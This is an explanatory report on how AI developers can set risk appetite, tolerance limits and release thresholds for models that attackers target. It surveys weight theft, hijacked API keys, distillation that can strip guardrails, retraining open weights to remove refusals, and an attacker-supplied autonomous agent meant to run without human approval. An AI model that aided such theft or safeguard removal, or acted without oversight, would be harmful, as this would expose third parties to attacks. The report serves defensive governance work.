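# Setting risk appetite and release thresholds for AI systems that attackers target

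## What risk appetite, risk tolerance and release thresholds mean

A company that builds an advanced AI model has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which abilities. Risk appetite, risk tolerance and release thresholds are limits that govern this decision. Appetite and tolerance come from corporate risk management, where boards use them mainly for risks to the organisation itself, but much of the harm from a badly judged AI release would fall on people outside the company.

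Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A browser maker could use it to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. The developer might keep the model in-house, give a few security firms access, sell a version that refuses to write attack code, or publish the whole model for anyone to download.

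OpenAI faced such a decision in November 2026 and announced the outcome in *GPT‑6 Cyber: Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents*. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, from UA.News, reports that the company rated the model "Critical" on its own cyber risk scale and released it first to a limited group of verified customers. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help build working exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These capabilities explain both why defenders want the model and why OpenAI limited its release.

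Developers facing similar release decisions have chosen differently. OpenAI planned a broad release of its general-purpose model Astra but kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave it to vetted security experts, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

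### From a risk to a release decision

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Some definitions are broader. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts only harm as risk and considers benefits later, when deciding how much risk is acceptable. This order is better for a release decision because a developer who subtracts benefits within the risk estimate can no longer see how much harm it is accepting.

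A single number also doesn't capture likelihood and severity well. A 10% chance of a $100 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss have the same expected loss, $10 million, yet a board might well accept one and refuse the other. Koessler and colleagues note that, for this or a similar reason, regulators who set limits on deaths usually specify several pairs of likelihood and severity rather than one average.

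For the flaw-finding model, the chain from a broad statement to a release decision might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The broad amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims, usually in words from its board | We want defenders to have strong tools, and we accept very little risk of enabling serious attacks on essential services |
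| Risk tolerance | A specific, checkable limit on one kind of risk, derived from the appetite | All releases of this model together may raise the yearly chance of an attack costing over $1 billion by at most 0.5 percentage points |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or withhold the model | The model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software without human help |
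| Release threshold | The condition a particular model must meet before the developer offers it in a particular way | For the public version, skilled testers fail to obtain a working exploit in two weeks; for the full version, every customer has passed vetting |

An engineer cannot test a model against the appetite statement, so a tolerance statement has to follow it. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a tolerance statement is always more specific than the appetite statement behind it. In one of its examples, a government agency wants its mission-critical systems to be safe from known flaws. The tolerance statement gives staff 14 days from discovery to patch any flaw with the top severity score of 10, and anyone with the maintenance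 records can check whether they met that deadline.

The developer then compares the estimated risk with the limit. Suppose its analysts estimate that unrestricted public access would add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, which is four times the limit. They estimate that a public version with the cyber abilities blocked would add 0.4 points, and that the full version, released only to vetted security teams, would add 0.1. These lower figures are residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Each option is within the limit on its own. If the developer does both and the risks simply add up, the total is 0.5 points, which equals the limit and leaves no safety margin, the gap between estimate and limit that allows for error in the estimate.

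If the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, Quinn and colleagues say practitioners can add controls, shift part of the risk to someone else, for example through insurance, or ask their managers whether the tolerance should change. If nothing affordable works, they must avoid the risk, which here means not releasing the model in that form.

Nobody can currently say with much confidence that a release adds 0.4 points rather than 4, which makes it hard to check whether the release stays within a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. It is far easier to test whether a model can exploit an unknown flaw than to forecast the damage. But capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they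 are, and how prepared society is for them.

It also depends on what those people already have. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given the other models and tools available. If criminals can already download an equally good tool for finding flaws, the marginal risk of releasing another is small. The tolerance in the table limits marginal risk, because it applies to the rise in the yearly chance of an attack, not the chance itself.

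A release threshold applies to a model and a form of access together. Any question about whether Astra "was safe to release" needs to specify which version and to whom, because OpenAI gave different answers for the public and for its testers.

### How sources use the words

Policies use the same risk terms in different ways. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite* gives two main definitions. The first, which NIST traces to COSO, is the "types and amount of risk, on a broad level," that an organisation will accept "in its pursuit of value". Five American accounting, finance and auditing associations sponsor COSO, and many companies follow its risk management framework. The second, from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is the "broad-based amount of risk" an organisation accepts "in pursuit of its mission/vision". The mention of types is worth keeping because a developer may be willing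 to lose money on a product but not to help anyone attack a hospital, and a single amount cannot express that difference.

Sources agree less on what risk tolerance means. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), written for COSO, describes it as the acceptable variation around a specific objective. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI framework, describes it as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", which sounds closer to appetite. Boultwood, writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, uses tolerance for the specific maximum risk an organisation will take, and thresholds for the levels at which it monitors how close it is to that maximum.

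The sources disagree about which limit lies inside the other. In one of Rittenberg and Martens's examples, a financial company's appetite for losses on bad loans ends at 0.25% of its loan portfolio, but its tolerance extends a little further, with serious corrective action expected beyond 0.28%. Quinn and colleagues instead put tolerance inside the appetite that senior leaders have set. An executive who reports a risk as "beyond our appetite but within tolerance" therefore makes sense under the first convention but admits a breach under the second.

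Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. They give "risk tolerance" as another name for it and note that people who deal with business risks sometimes call it "risk appetite". They also point out that OpenAI used "risk thresholds" in its 2023 safety policy for what were really levels of model ability.

From here on, "appetite" means the broad statement and "tolerance" means a specific limit within it. A "risk threshold", as Koessler and colleagues use the term, is a tolerance expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. "Capability threshold" and "release threshold" have the meanings given in the table, even where a company uses different names.

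### Weights, access and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Developers spend a lot of money to produce them, but the weights fit in files that a person can copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on computers the company controls. A user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. The company can screen the request, refuse it, keep a record, close the account, or change the model next week. Max Justicz, a start-up founder with a hobbyist's interest in security, used a hosted OpenAI model to find a severe flaw in software that Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, depends on. It took him two hours. He later complained that OpenAI seemed to have weakened the service for this kind of work, as Fernholz reported in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*.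 Whether or not he was right, a company can weaken a model after release only if it hosts the model.

The developer of a downloadable, or open-weight, model publishes the weights so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor what users do or recall the copies, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Security professionals told Fernholz that they are at a disadvantage when they lack the best hosted models, while attackers can use open-weight models with the protections removed. This supports giving defenders wider access to hosted models, but it is a poor argument for publishing the strongest weights, because attackers could then remove the protections from a better model.

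A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model is in the same position as someone who downloaded them, and release thresholds do not prevent the theft. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, is slower but requires only access to the service. OpenAI reported a rise in distillation attempts when it released GPT-6 Cyber, according to UA.News.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Refusals are the most visible kind. AFP reported that Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring and user vetting. Security engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and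 colleagues, 2025) uses it for the controls that protect a computer system and the information in it. An AI developer needs to protect the model from thieves and the public from some of the model's users.

The safeguards a developer can rely on depend on how the model is released. Once someone downloads a model, the developer can no longer vet users or monitor their accounts, and whoever runs the model can switch off any classifier that comes with it or retrain it to remove refusals. Estimates of residual risk for a downloadable model should therefore assume that a determined attacker faces few safeguards or none.

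Trusted access is an intermediate option in which a developer offers a stronger or less restricted version of a model only to vetted users. Anthropic's programme has three tiers, each with its own applicant checks and security controls (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*).

A developer may also have to justify its decision to others. One way is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case for offering the flaw-finding model to vetted teams would rest on evidence such as test results and the quality of the vetting, but would not cover publishing the weights.

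### Risk to the company and risk to society

Corporate risk management developed around what might happen to the organisation. Quinn and colleagues' guide to integrating cybersecurity with other enterprise risks lists financial, legal, operational and reputational risks among those that senior leaders must manage. It also lists safety, and a few of Rittenberg and Martens's examples concern outsiders, such as a health service's patients. Most of their examples, though, concern the organisation itself, typically lost capital, late orders or a university's standing in research.

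Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that staked its survival on a new military vehicle. The board debated the risk at length, and investors who knew about it drove the share price to historic lows. Rittenberg and Martens approve, which seems fair for this kind of gamble because the shareholders who stood to lose had been told of the risk and could sell. When criminals use an AI model to help shut down a hospital, its patients have not been told of the risk or given a way to opt out.

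Koessler and colleagues separate business risks, such as financial, legal and reputational loss, from societal risks to individuals, groups and society as a whole, and they set limits only for societal risks. If an attack costs its victims $1 billion and costs the developer $50 million in settlements and lost customers, a board that counts only the developer's losses will work from a figure one-twentieth the size of the victims' losses. Insurance could reduce the developer's losses to almost nothing without reducing the harm to the victims.

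Fear for its reputation gives a company some reason to care about harm to others, but only harm that somebody can trace back to the model, and a stolen database does not show which tool the attacker used to find a way in. Risk to society and risk to the company can also conflict. Holding a model back lowers the risk to society but may lose the company customers, so a board with a very low appetite for societal harm may need a fairly high one for commercial loss. If a board states a "low risk appetite" without specifying whose risk, that could justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

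In some industries, regulators rather than companies set the limit on societal risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation regulators, who say failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The three researchers think regulators are also the most legitimate people to set such limits for AI. NIST's AI framework, now under revision, sets no such limit and leaves risk tolerance to organisations and the laws and norms that apply to them. NIST advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage them sufficiently, but it does not quantify "catastrophic" or "sufficiently".

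## What attackers seek from AI systems and how this changes the risk

American aviation regulators can set a limit on failures per flight-hour partly because engineers can measure how often parts fail. An AI developer also has to allow for people who try to cause failures, and whose behaviour depends on what they hope to get. An attacker can gain four things from an AI system: a copy of the weights, use of a hosted model through someone else's account, the model's abilities through distillation, or harmful help through an ordinary account. The safeguards the developer still has, and the chance of stopping the damage, differ in each case.

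| What the attacker gains | Who mainly seeks it | Safeguards that survive | Can the developer undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | States and extortion gangs | None that the thief can't remove | No |
| Stolen access to a hosted model | Criminals, including some who resell it | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring, unless the stolen account is exempt; user vetting fails | It can cancel the access, but not reverse what the thief did with it |
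| The model's abilities, through distillation | Rival developers | Monitoring and bans while the rival collects answers; none in the finished copy | It can close the accounts, but not take back the answers |
| Harmful help through an ordinary account | Criminals, spies and propagandists | All of them | It can close the account, but not reverse the harm |

### A copy of the weights

A stolen copy of a model is as capable as the original, and the developer cannot monitor or recall it, as with a downloaded open-weight model. The thief still needs computers to run it, which is expensive for the largest models, but attackers steal computing power too. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes how suspected operators of UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, installed a downloadable model inside cloud systems they had broken into. This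 gave them free computing and avoided some of the monitoring by commercial AI services. Anyone could have downloaded that model legally, but a thief could run stolen weights in the same way.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna argued that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Few thefts of weights have come to light, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of Alper's Reuters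 report. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The small number of known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may not notice the theft. A company that does notice has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

Attackers have stolen proprietary models from other kinds of company. SiliconANGLE reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers took models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless the company paid. An extortionist may have no interest in running the model, and a victim who pays can't check whether the attackers have deleted their copies.

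### Stolen access to a hosted model

Customers' software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with a key, a secret code similar to a password. Someone who steals the key can use the model without having a copy of it. The requests still pass through the developer's computers, so refusals, classifiers and monitoring continue to work. Vetting fails because the developer thinks it is serving the customer it approved. The thief also stays anonymous and avoids account bans while the victim pays, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

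METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, sometimes before their release, disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was used to heavy traffic and odd errors from its own large tests, and because the credits were free, it had no spending limit to cut the attackers off. It revoked the key once it traced the problem.

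In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models, the most capable available. METR turned off nearly all its public-facing services while it investigated. It found no sign that the hackers had reached any non-public data, although it had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle. METR called both incidents near-misses.

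The May incident matters more for release decisions, even though the attackers seem to have got nothing. METR's most sensitive keys give access to unreleased models and to models without their normal safeguards. If someone steals such a key, the developer can't count on refusals or classifiers to limit the damage. Trusted access to a less restricted model creates the same problem. The residual risk of a limited release therefore depends partly on how well each tester and customer protects their account. To reduce this risk, OpenAI announced in April 2026 that members of its trusted access programme for cybersecurity must log in with passkeys or physical security keys, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*.

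Thieves have also found more harmful uses for stolen access. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told IT Brew that in 2024 they mostly wanted to use AI services for free. They later turned to underground markets, and by June 2026 Sysdig had seen someone use an exposed model to power an automated attack tool, though only in testing. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's survey of cases it disrupted, describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects they have links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. They broke into a French retail chain, and the key's eventual cancellation did not help the chain.

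Symantec, another security company, tried to observe such thieves with a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service. By 21 October 2026, when Symantec published its findings, the decoy had logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Most were searches for exposed services or settings, or attempts to use stolen keys. One attacker sent the full instructions for an AI agent that could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, but the decoy did not carry them out.

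TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that Symantec did not say how many attackers sent the 127,000 requests or how many real victims they compromised. There may have been only a few attackers. In a separate operation, investigators traced tens of thousands of attacks to a single actor with several aliases, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Symantec's count is good evidence that an unprotected AI service will attract attackers, but it is little evidence of how likely someone is to break into a well-protected one.

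### The model's abilities, through distillation

Through distillation a rival developer can imitate a model, perhaps imperfectly, without breaking into the computers that hold its weights.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The targeted models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and saves them a lot of time and money.

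China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the American claims a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Chinese commerce ministry in turn accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong, because developers have reported it from their own records. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a developer checking accounts one at a time may see nothing unusual.

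It is less clear how much the copying contributed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". But the volume of text collected does not show how much training on it improved a model, and both Congress and the American companies have an interest in a high estimate. The agencies' details also need some caution, because they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

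Distillation also happens outside China. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that private companies all over the world, as well as researchers, had frequently tried to extract the abilities of Google's models.

While a rival is collecting answers, the developer can still monitor and close accounts. Since one company may see only part of a campaign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about suspected distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The US agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers, or moving them to a weaker model, without telling them (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026)). This could work, but a legitimate customer whose heavy use looks suspicious would also get worse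 answers without knowing why.

The original developer cannot control the finished copy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned that distillation can strip out guardrails. He was referring to guardrails meant to keep answers politically neutral, but a rival is equally free to leave out refusals to help with cyberattacks.

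If the rival then publishes its model's weights, the loss can't be reversed. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its full weights on 27 July, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. If the agencies are right, some of the capability Anthropic offered through a monitored service is now in files that anyone can keep and alter.

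A developer can reduce the risk from distillation before the copying starts by limiting what the public version of a model will do. A rival can train only on answers it receives, so if the public version refuses to write attack code, the rival gets few direct examples of attack code to learn from, although general programming skill would still carry over. The same limits reduce the risk from misuse, but both benefits depend on customers with trusted access not passing on what they get.

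### Harmful help through an ordinary account

Many attackers open an account and ask for help. Every safeguard on a hosted model applies to them, and the developer can learn from what they try. Anthropic reported on such activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers and propaganda institutions.

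One actor used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers the actor's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The actor stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it described, but closing an account does not undo the exposure of stolen records.

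Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain why it found none, but attackers may also have considered the less capable models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. Because the report covers only the most notable cases Anthropic detected, it can't show how common misuse is.

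A refusal also matters less if the attacker can use another model. Cisco Talos, a security research group, watched one attacker give up on a restricted model and switch to an unrestricted one, which completed the task. The refusal reduced the restricted model's developer's contribution to the harm, but the attack went ahead. An estimate of marginal risk has to account for both the few options that releasing the restricted model added for this attacker and the little protection that its refusal gave the victim.

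### Why past frequencies predict poorly

Thieves choose their targets, and a more valuable AI model justifies more effort to steal it. Past thefts are therefore a less reliable guide to future ones than past house fires are for insurers, because most fires don't depend on how much somebody would gain from burning a particular house.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to steal a developer's weights costs $2 million and has a 1% chance of success. A thief who cares only about money will try it only if the weights are worth more than $200 million. If the current model is worth $100 million to the thief, the developer will see no attempt. If the next model is worth $1 billion, the same attempt has an expected return of $10 million, so it is worth making. Spending $6 million to raise the chance of success to 3% would pay even better. The developer's defences haven't changed, and it could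 not have foreseen the attempt from its clean record. A state may be willing to spend far more than a financial calculation would justify.

A clean record would be weak evidence of low risk even if attackers never changed. If five companies each had a 14% chance of a theft every year, all five would still go four years without one about one time in twenty.

Google's 2026 reports show how quickly evidence about attacks on AI can become outdated. In February, its analysts had seen no direct attacks by state-backed or similarly advanced groups on frontier models or generative AI products. By September, they had reported that a range of attackers, from state-sponsored spies to extortion gangs, increasingly targeted proprietary models and AI research in the second quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The two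 findings aren't directly comparable, because the later one also covers companies outside the AI industry. Still, a developer who relied on the February report to estimate the chance of an attack during the rest of the year would probably have estimated it too low.

A developer's release decisions also affect how much effort attackers will put into stealing a model. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release publicly, it tells thieves that the weights, and the accounts of the few people with access, are worth stealing. If another developer later publishes an equally capable model, attackers have less reason to steal the first one, and a theft would add less risk.

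For a new model, it is better to start by asking who would want it, what it would be worth to them and how much they could spend. Security levels follow the same logic, because they grade a developer's defences by the most capable attacker they can stop. Past incidents are still useful as a check, because an estimate is too low if it rates an attack as unlikely when attackers have already carried it out.

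## How an organisation writes a risk appetite statement

A risk appetite statement sets out which risks an organisation will accept, how much of each, and what its managers will do as they approach a limit. Management usually drafts it and asks the board to agree, as Rittenberg and Martens recommend. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own level of acceptable risk where no law or industry guideline does, so AI developers have no standard figure to copy.

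The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks, published an *Enterprise Risk Appetite Statement* (2019) covering risks to the agency itself. Its guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets describe what it expects of their risk appetite statements, and it expects more of those statements than it did of its own.

### From a list of risks to a review date

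An organisation starts by listing the kinds of risk it faces. Boultwood recommends a short statement for each critical risk on the organisation's existing list, so that departments use the same names and their reports can be combined. The OCC has nine categories, including technology, legal and reputation risk, and divides most of them further. Under technology, it has a low appetite for unauthorised access to sensitive data but a moderate one for system performance problems. An AI developer could start with what attackers want (weights, stolen access, distillation and harmful help) and then add the harm from holding a model back.

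The drafters then state the appetite for each risk. Staff learn little from "low", "moderate" or "high" until someone defines them. The OCC's definitions are useful because they cover conflicts between objectives. The agency prefers not to trade off an objective against others where its risk appetite is low, but will do so in certain circumstances where its appetite is moderate. An OCC manager who could speed up a system by loosening controls on access to personal data therefore knows which objective should give way.

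Each risk also needs an owner, a named person who watches the measures and can act on them. The OCC's statement doesn't assign owners to individual categories, but in its guidelines for banks, the OCC holds business units accountable for the risks they take and expects a separate risk team to check their assessments. No business-unit executive may oversee that team, and its head has unrestricted access to the board. The team must tell the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive over risk. AI developers need this separation too, because an executive whose sales target depends on launching on time shouldn't be the only one to estimate the launch's risk.

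The OCC attached no numbers to its own ratings, but it expects a large bank to set quantitative limits as well as describe its appetite in words. Banks seem to agree. RMA, an association for bank risk managers, drew on a working group that included six of the eight most systemically important US banks, and it puts numerical measures at the core of an appetite statement. A limit can include a condition. In one of Rittenberg and Martens's examples, a maker of wood products aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet, but staff may accept up to 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10%. Staff can check both figures, and management has decided in advance how much quality it will give up for that saving.

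Separate limits must also add up to an acceptable total risk. *From Guidance to Action*, a paper for COSO (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), warns against accepting "medium" risks in one project after another until the total is large. If a developer lets each product add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack and then launches six, it may have accepted 1.2 points without anyone deciding to accept that total. To address this problem, the OCC's guidelines require the limits for a bank's units, taken together, to stay within the bank's overall limit.

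Managers need to hear about a problem before the organisation reaches its limit. The OCC wants banks to set limits that prompt action while earnings, capital and liquidity are still adequate. Banks must also decide in advance when and how to report a breach to the board and the OCC, depending on its severity, and explain in writing how they will resolve it. Luttenton and colleagues give the example of a bank moving into riskier loans. The bank sets an acceptable level of losses relative to returns and watches for early signs of late payment. If those signs go outside an acceptable range, it lends less and tightens its checks.

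Luttenton and colleagues suggest testing a statement by asking leaders three questions, which they should be able to answer without looking at the policy: what they will accept, how they will know they are near the limit, and what they will do if they cross it. They also suggest that a leader should be able to apply a limit to a real decision in under 60 seconds. That is unrealistic for a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, which analysts may need weeks to estimate, but reasonable for a limit on a simple indicator, such as the number of people who can copy the weights.

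Finally, the statement needs a review date. The OCC expects bank boards to approve their statements at least once a year, and sooner if the business or its risks change materially. Boards should also receive monitoring reports at least quarterly. A year between reviews is too long for an AI developer whose next model may attract different attackers.

Luttenton and colleagues advise managers to treat new limits as working hypotheses and adjust them "without blame". This works for loan losses because a bank that sets a limit slightly too high usually finds out through losses it can bear. An AI developer, however, may find out that its misuse limit was too loose only after a disaster. The developer should also be wary of raising a limit just when a launch would breach it, and someone outside the launch team should record the reason for any such change.

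American Banker's *OCC Releases Its First Risk Appetite Statement* reported that the OCC rated its own risk appetite "overall conservative" in 2016. In 2019 the agency changed the rating to overall moderate. Because the 2019 ratings have no numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the agency had decided to take more risk or had only changed the label.

### Specimens for an AI developer and a bank

The following statement is for an invented company that has built the flaw-finding model described earlier, and all the figures are invented too. The board reviews the statement every three months and before the company releases a more capable model. If the limits conflict, those on theft and misuse take priority.

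| Risk | Appetite | Owner | Limit | Early warning and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Very low: we will delay launches and lose revenue to avoid it | Head of security | At most a 0.5% chance a year that anyone steals our strongest model | If the estimate reaches 0.3%, or outside testers break into a computer that holds weights, the owner tells the chief executive within a day and the board within three. We restrict staff access until we fix the cause |
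| Misuse by customers | Low: we accept some misuse because defenders need the tool | Head of safeguards | All our releases together add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack costing outsiders over $1 billion | At 0.4 points, the owner tells the chief executive and the board. We stop opening accounts with cyber abilities |
| Harm from withholding a defensive tool | Moderate: we accept some delay while we vet users | Head of defender access | Teams that maintain essential software get help within 30 days of applying | On day 20, the owner tells the chief executive which teams are still waiting. If we can't safely give a team access, we run the model on its software ourselves and report the flaws |

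A developer that counted only the harm from releases would get its best score by releasing nothing, even if criminals then found the flaws first. The third row corrects for this, but a company could abuse it, because a release that helps defenders usually also earns money. The limit therefore counts teams helped rather than sales. A developer can also run the model on a team's behalf, which gives defenders much of the benefit without giving anyone else access.

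The 30-day limit is easy to check, but the 0.5% chance of theft depends on expert judgement. The early warning for theft therefore includes a successful break-in by testers, which the head of security can observe.

Now suppose a bank buys access to a hosted model to answer customers' questions and help staff process payments. Its statement, also invented, might read:

> We have a low appetite for errors that harm customers and a moderate one for delay. The model may cause at most $2 million in wrong payments a quarter. At $1.5 million, the head of payments tells the chief risk officer, and staff check every payment by hand. Spending through any one access key may not exceed $5,000 a day. We must be able to work for five days without the model. The board reviews this statement every year.

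The bank has no weights to protect, and it can check most of its limits against its own records. Most of the losses would fall on the bank or on customers it can repay. The spending cap, which METR lacked, limits the damage from a stolen key. The five-day rule covers an outage or a supplier's decision to withdraw the model.

The bank can't simply adopt the developer's ratings. NIST warns that a developer's risk measures may not match those of the organisation using the system, and a developer's "low" rating for help with cyberattacks doesn't measure the risk of wrong payments. The bank's statement also omits some harms. If a thief uses the bank's key to attack a hospital, the spending cap may shorten the attack, but none of the bank's limits covers the harm to patients, so the developer needs to count it under misuse.

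### Ways to say how much is too much

The developer's statement uses numerical limits, as some other industries do. The American aviation limit for failures that prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, or an average of one every 20 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Over 40 years, these limits amount to risks of about 0.4% and 0.004%.

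A numerical risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk its new model poses. But as Koessler and colleagues point out, it also gives the company a reason to underestimate that risk. Outsiders can detect a false patching record much more easily than an overly optimistic forecast of cybercrime.

The aviation figure also depends on its unit. At a rate of one serious failure per billion requests, a hosted model that answers two billion requests a day would fail seriously twice a day. A yearly limit on serious failures avoids this problem for a hosted model, but it works less well for published weights, which the developer can't recall at the end of the year.

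At the AI Action Summit, experts from aviation, nuclear power and AI discussed whether such limits could transfer to AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* records the objection that frontier AI's risks are hard to estimate because the technology is new, keeps changing, has little incident data and can do so many things. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason not to wait for a mature industry before setting a limit, but it doesn't make the estimates any better. AI developers have the added problem that attackers respond to the value of a model and the strength of its defences.

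A developer can still use a numerical limit if it decides in advance how to treat uncertainty. Suppose analysts think a release would add between 0.1 and 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, with a best estimate of 0.4. If the limit is 0.5 percentage points, the best estimate is within it, but the high estimate is ten times the limit. If the risk appetite statement doesn't specify which estimate to use, the developer can look at the figures first and then pick the estimate that gives the result it wants.

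Koessler and colleagues list other tests of acceptable risk, including whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this test, a developer keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost too much for the risk it removes. For example, the developer should spend $5 million a year on better vetting that prevents an expected $20 million of harm to outsiders, but need not spend $50 million on a further measure that prevents $1 million of harm.

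ALARP gives a company a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met a numerical limit. Without it, a developer whose estimated risk is 0.3 points against a limit of 0.5 could leave an easy-to-fix weakness in place. A company can also apply ALARP without knowing the total risk, provided analysts can estimate how much a particular safeguard would reduce it.

However, those estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. If the vetting prevents only $2 million of harm, it no longer pays for itself. The company that bears the cost also tends to decide what is "reasonable", and it might count revenue lost to a delayed launch as a cost of safety. The most serious problem is that ALARP sets no upper limit on risk. If no affordable defence can stop a state from stealing the weights, the developer can do everything practicable and still hold a model it can't protect. ALARP therefore works best below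 a maximum, as in the band between the two UK nuclear limits, where the risk is neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable.

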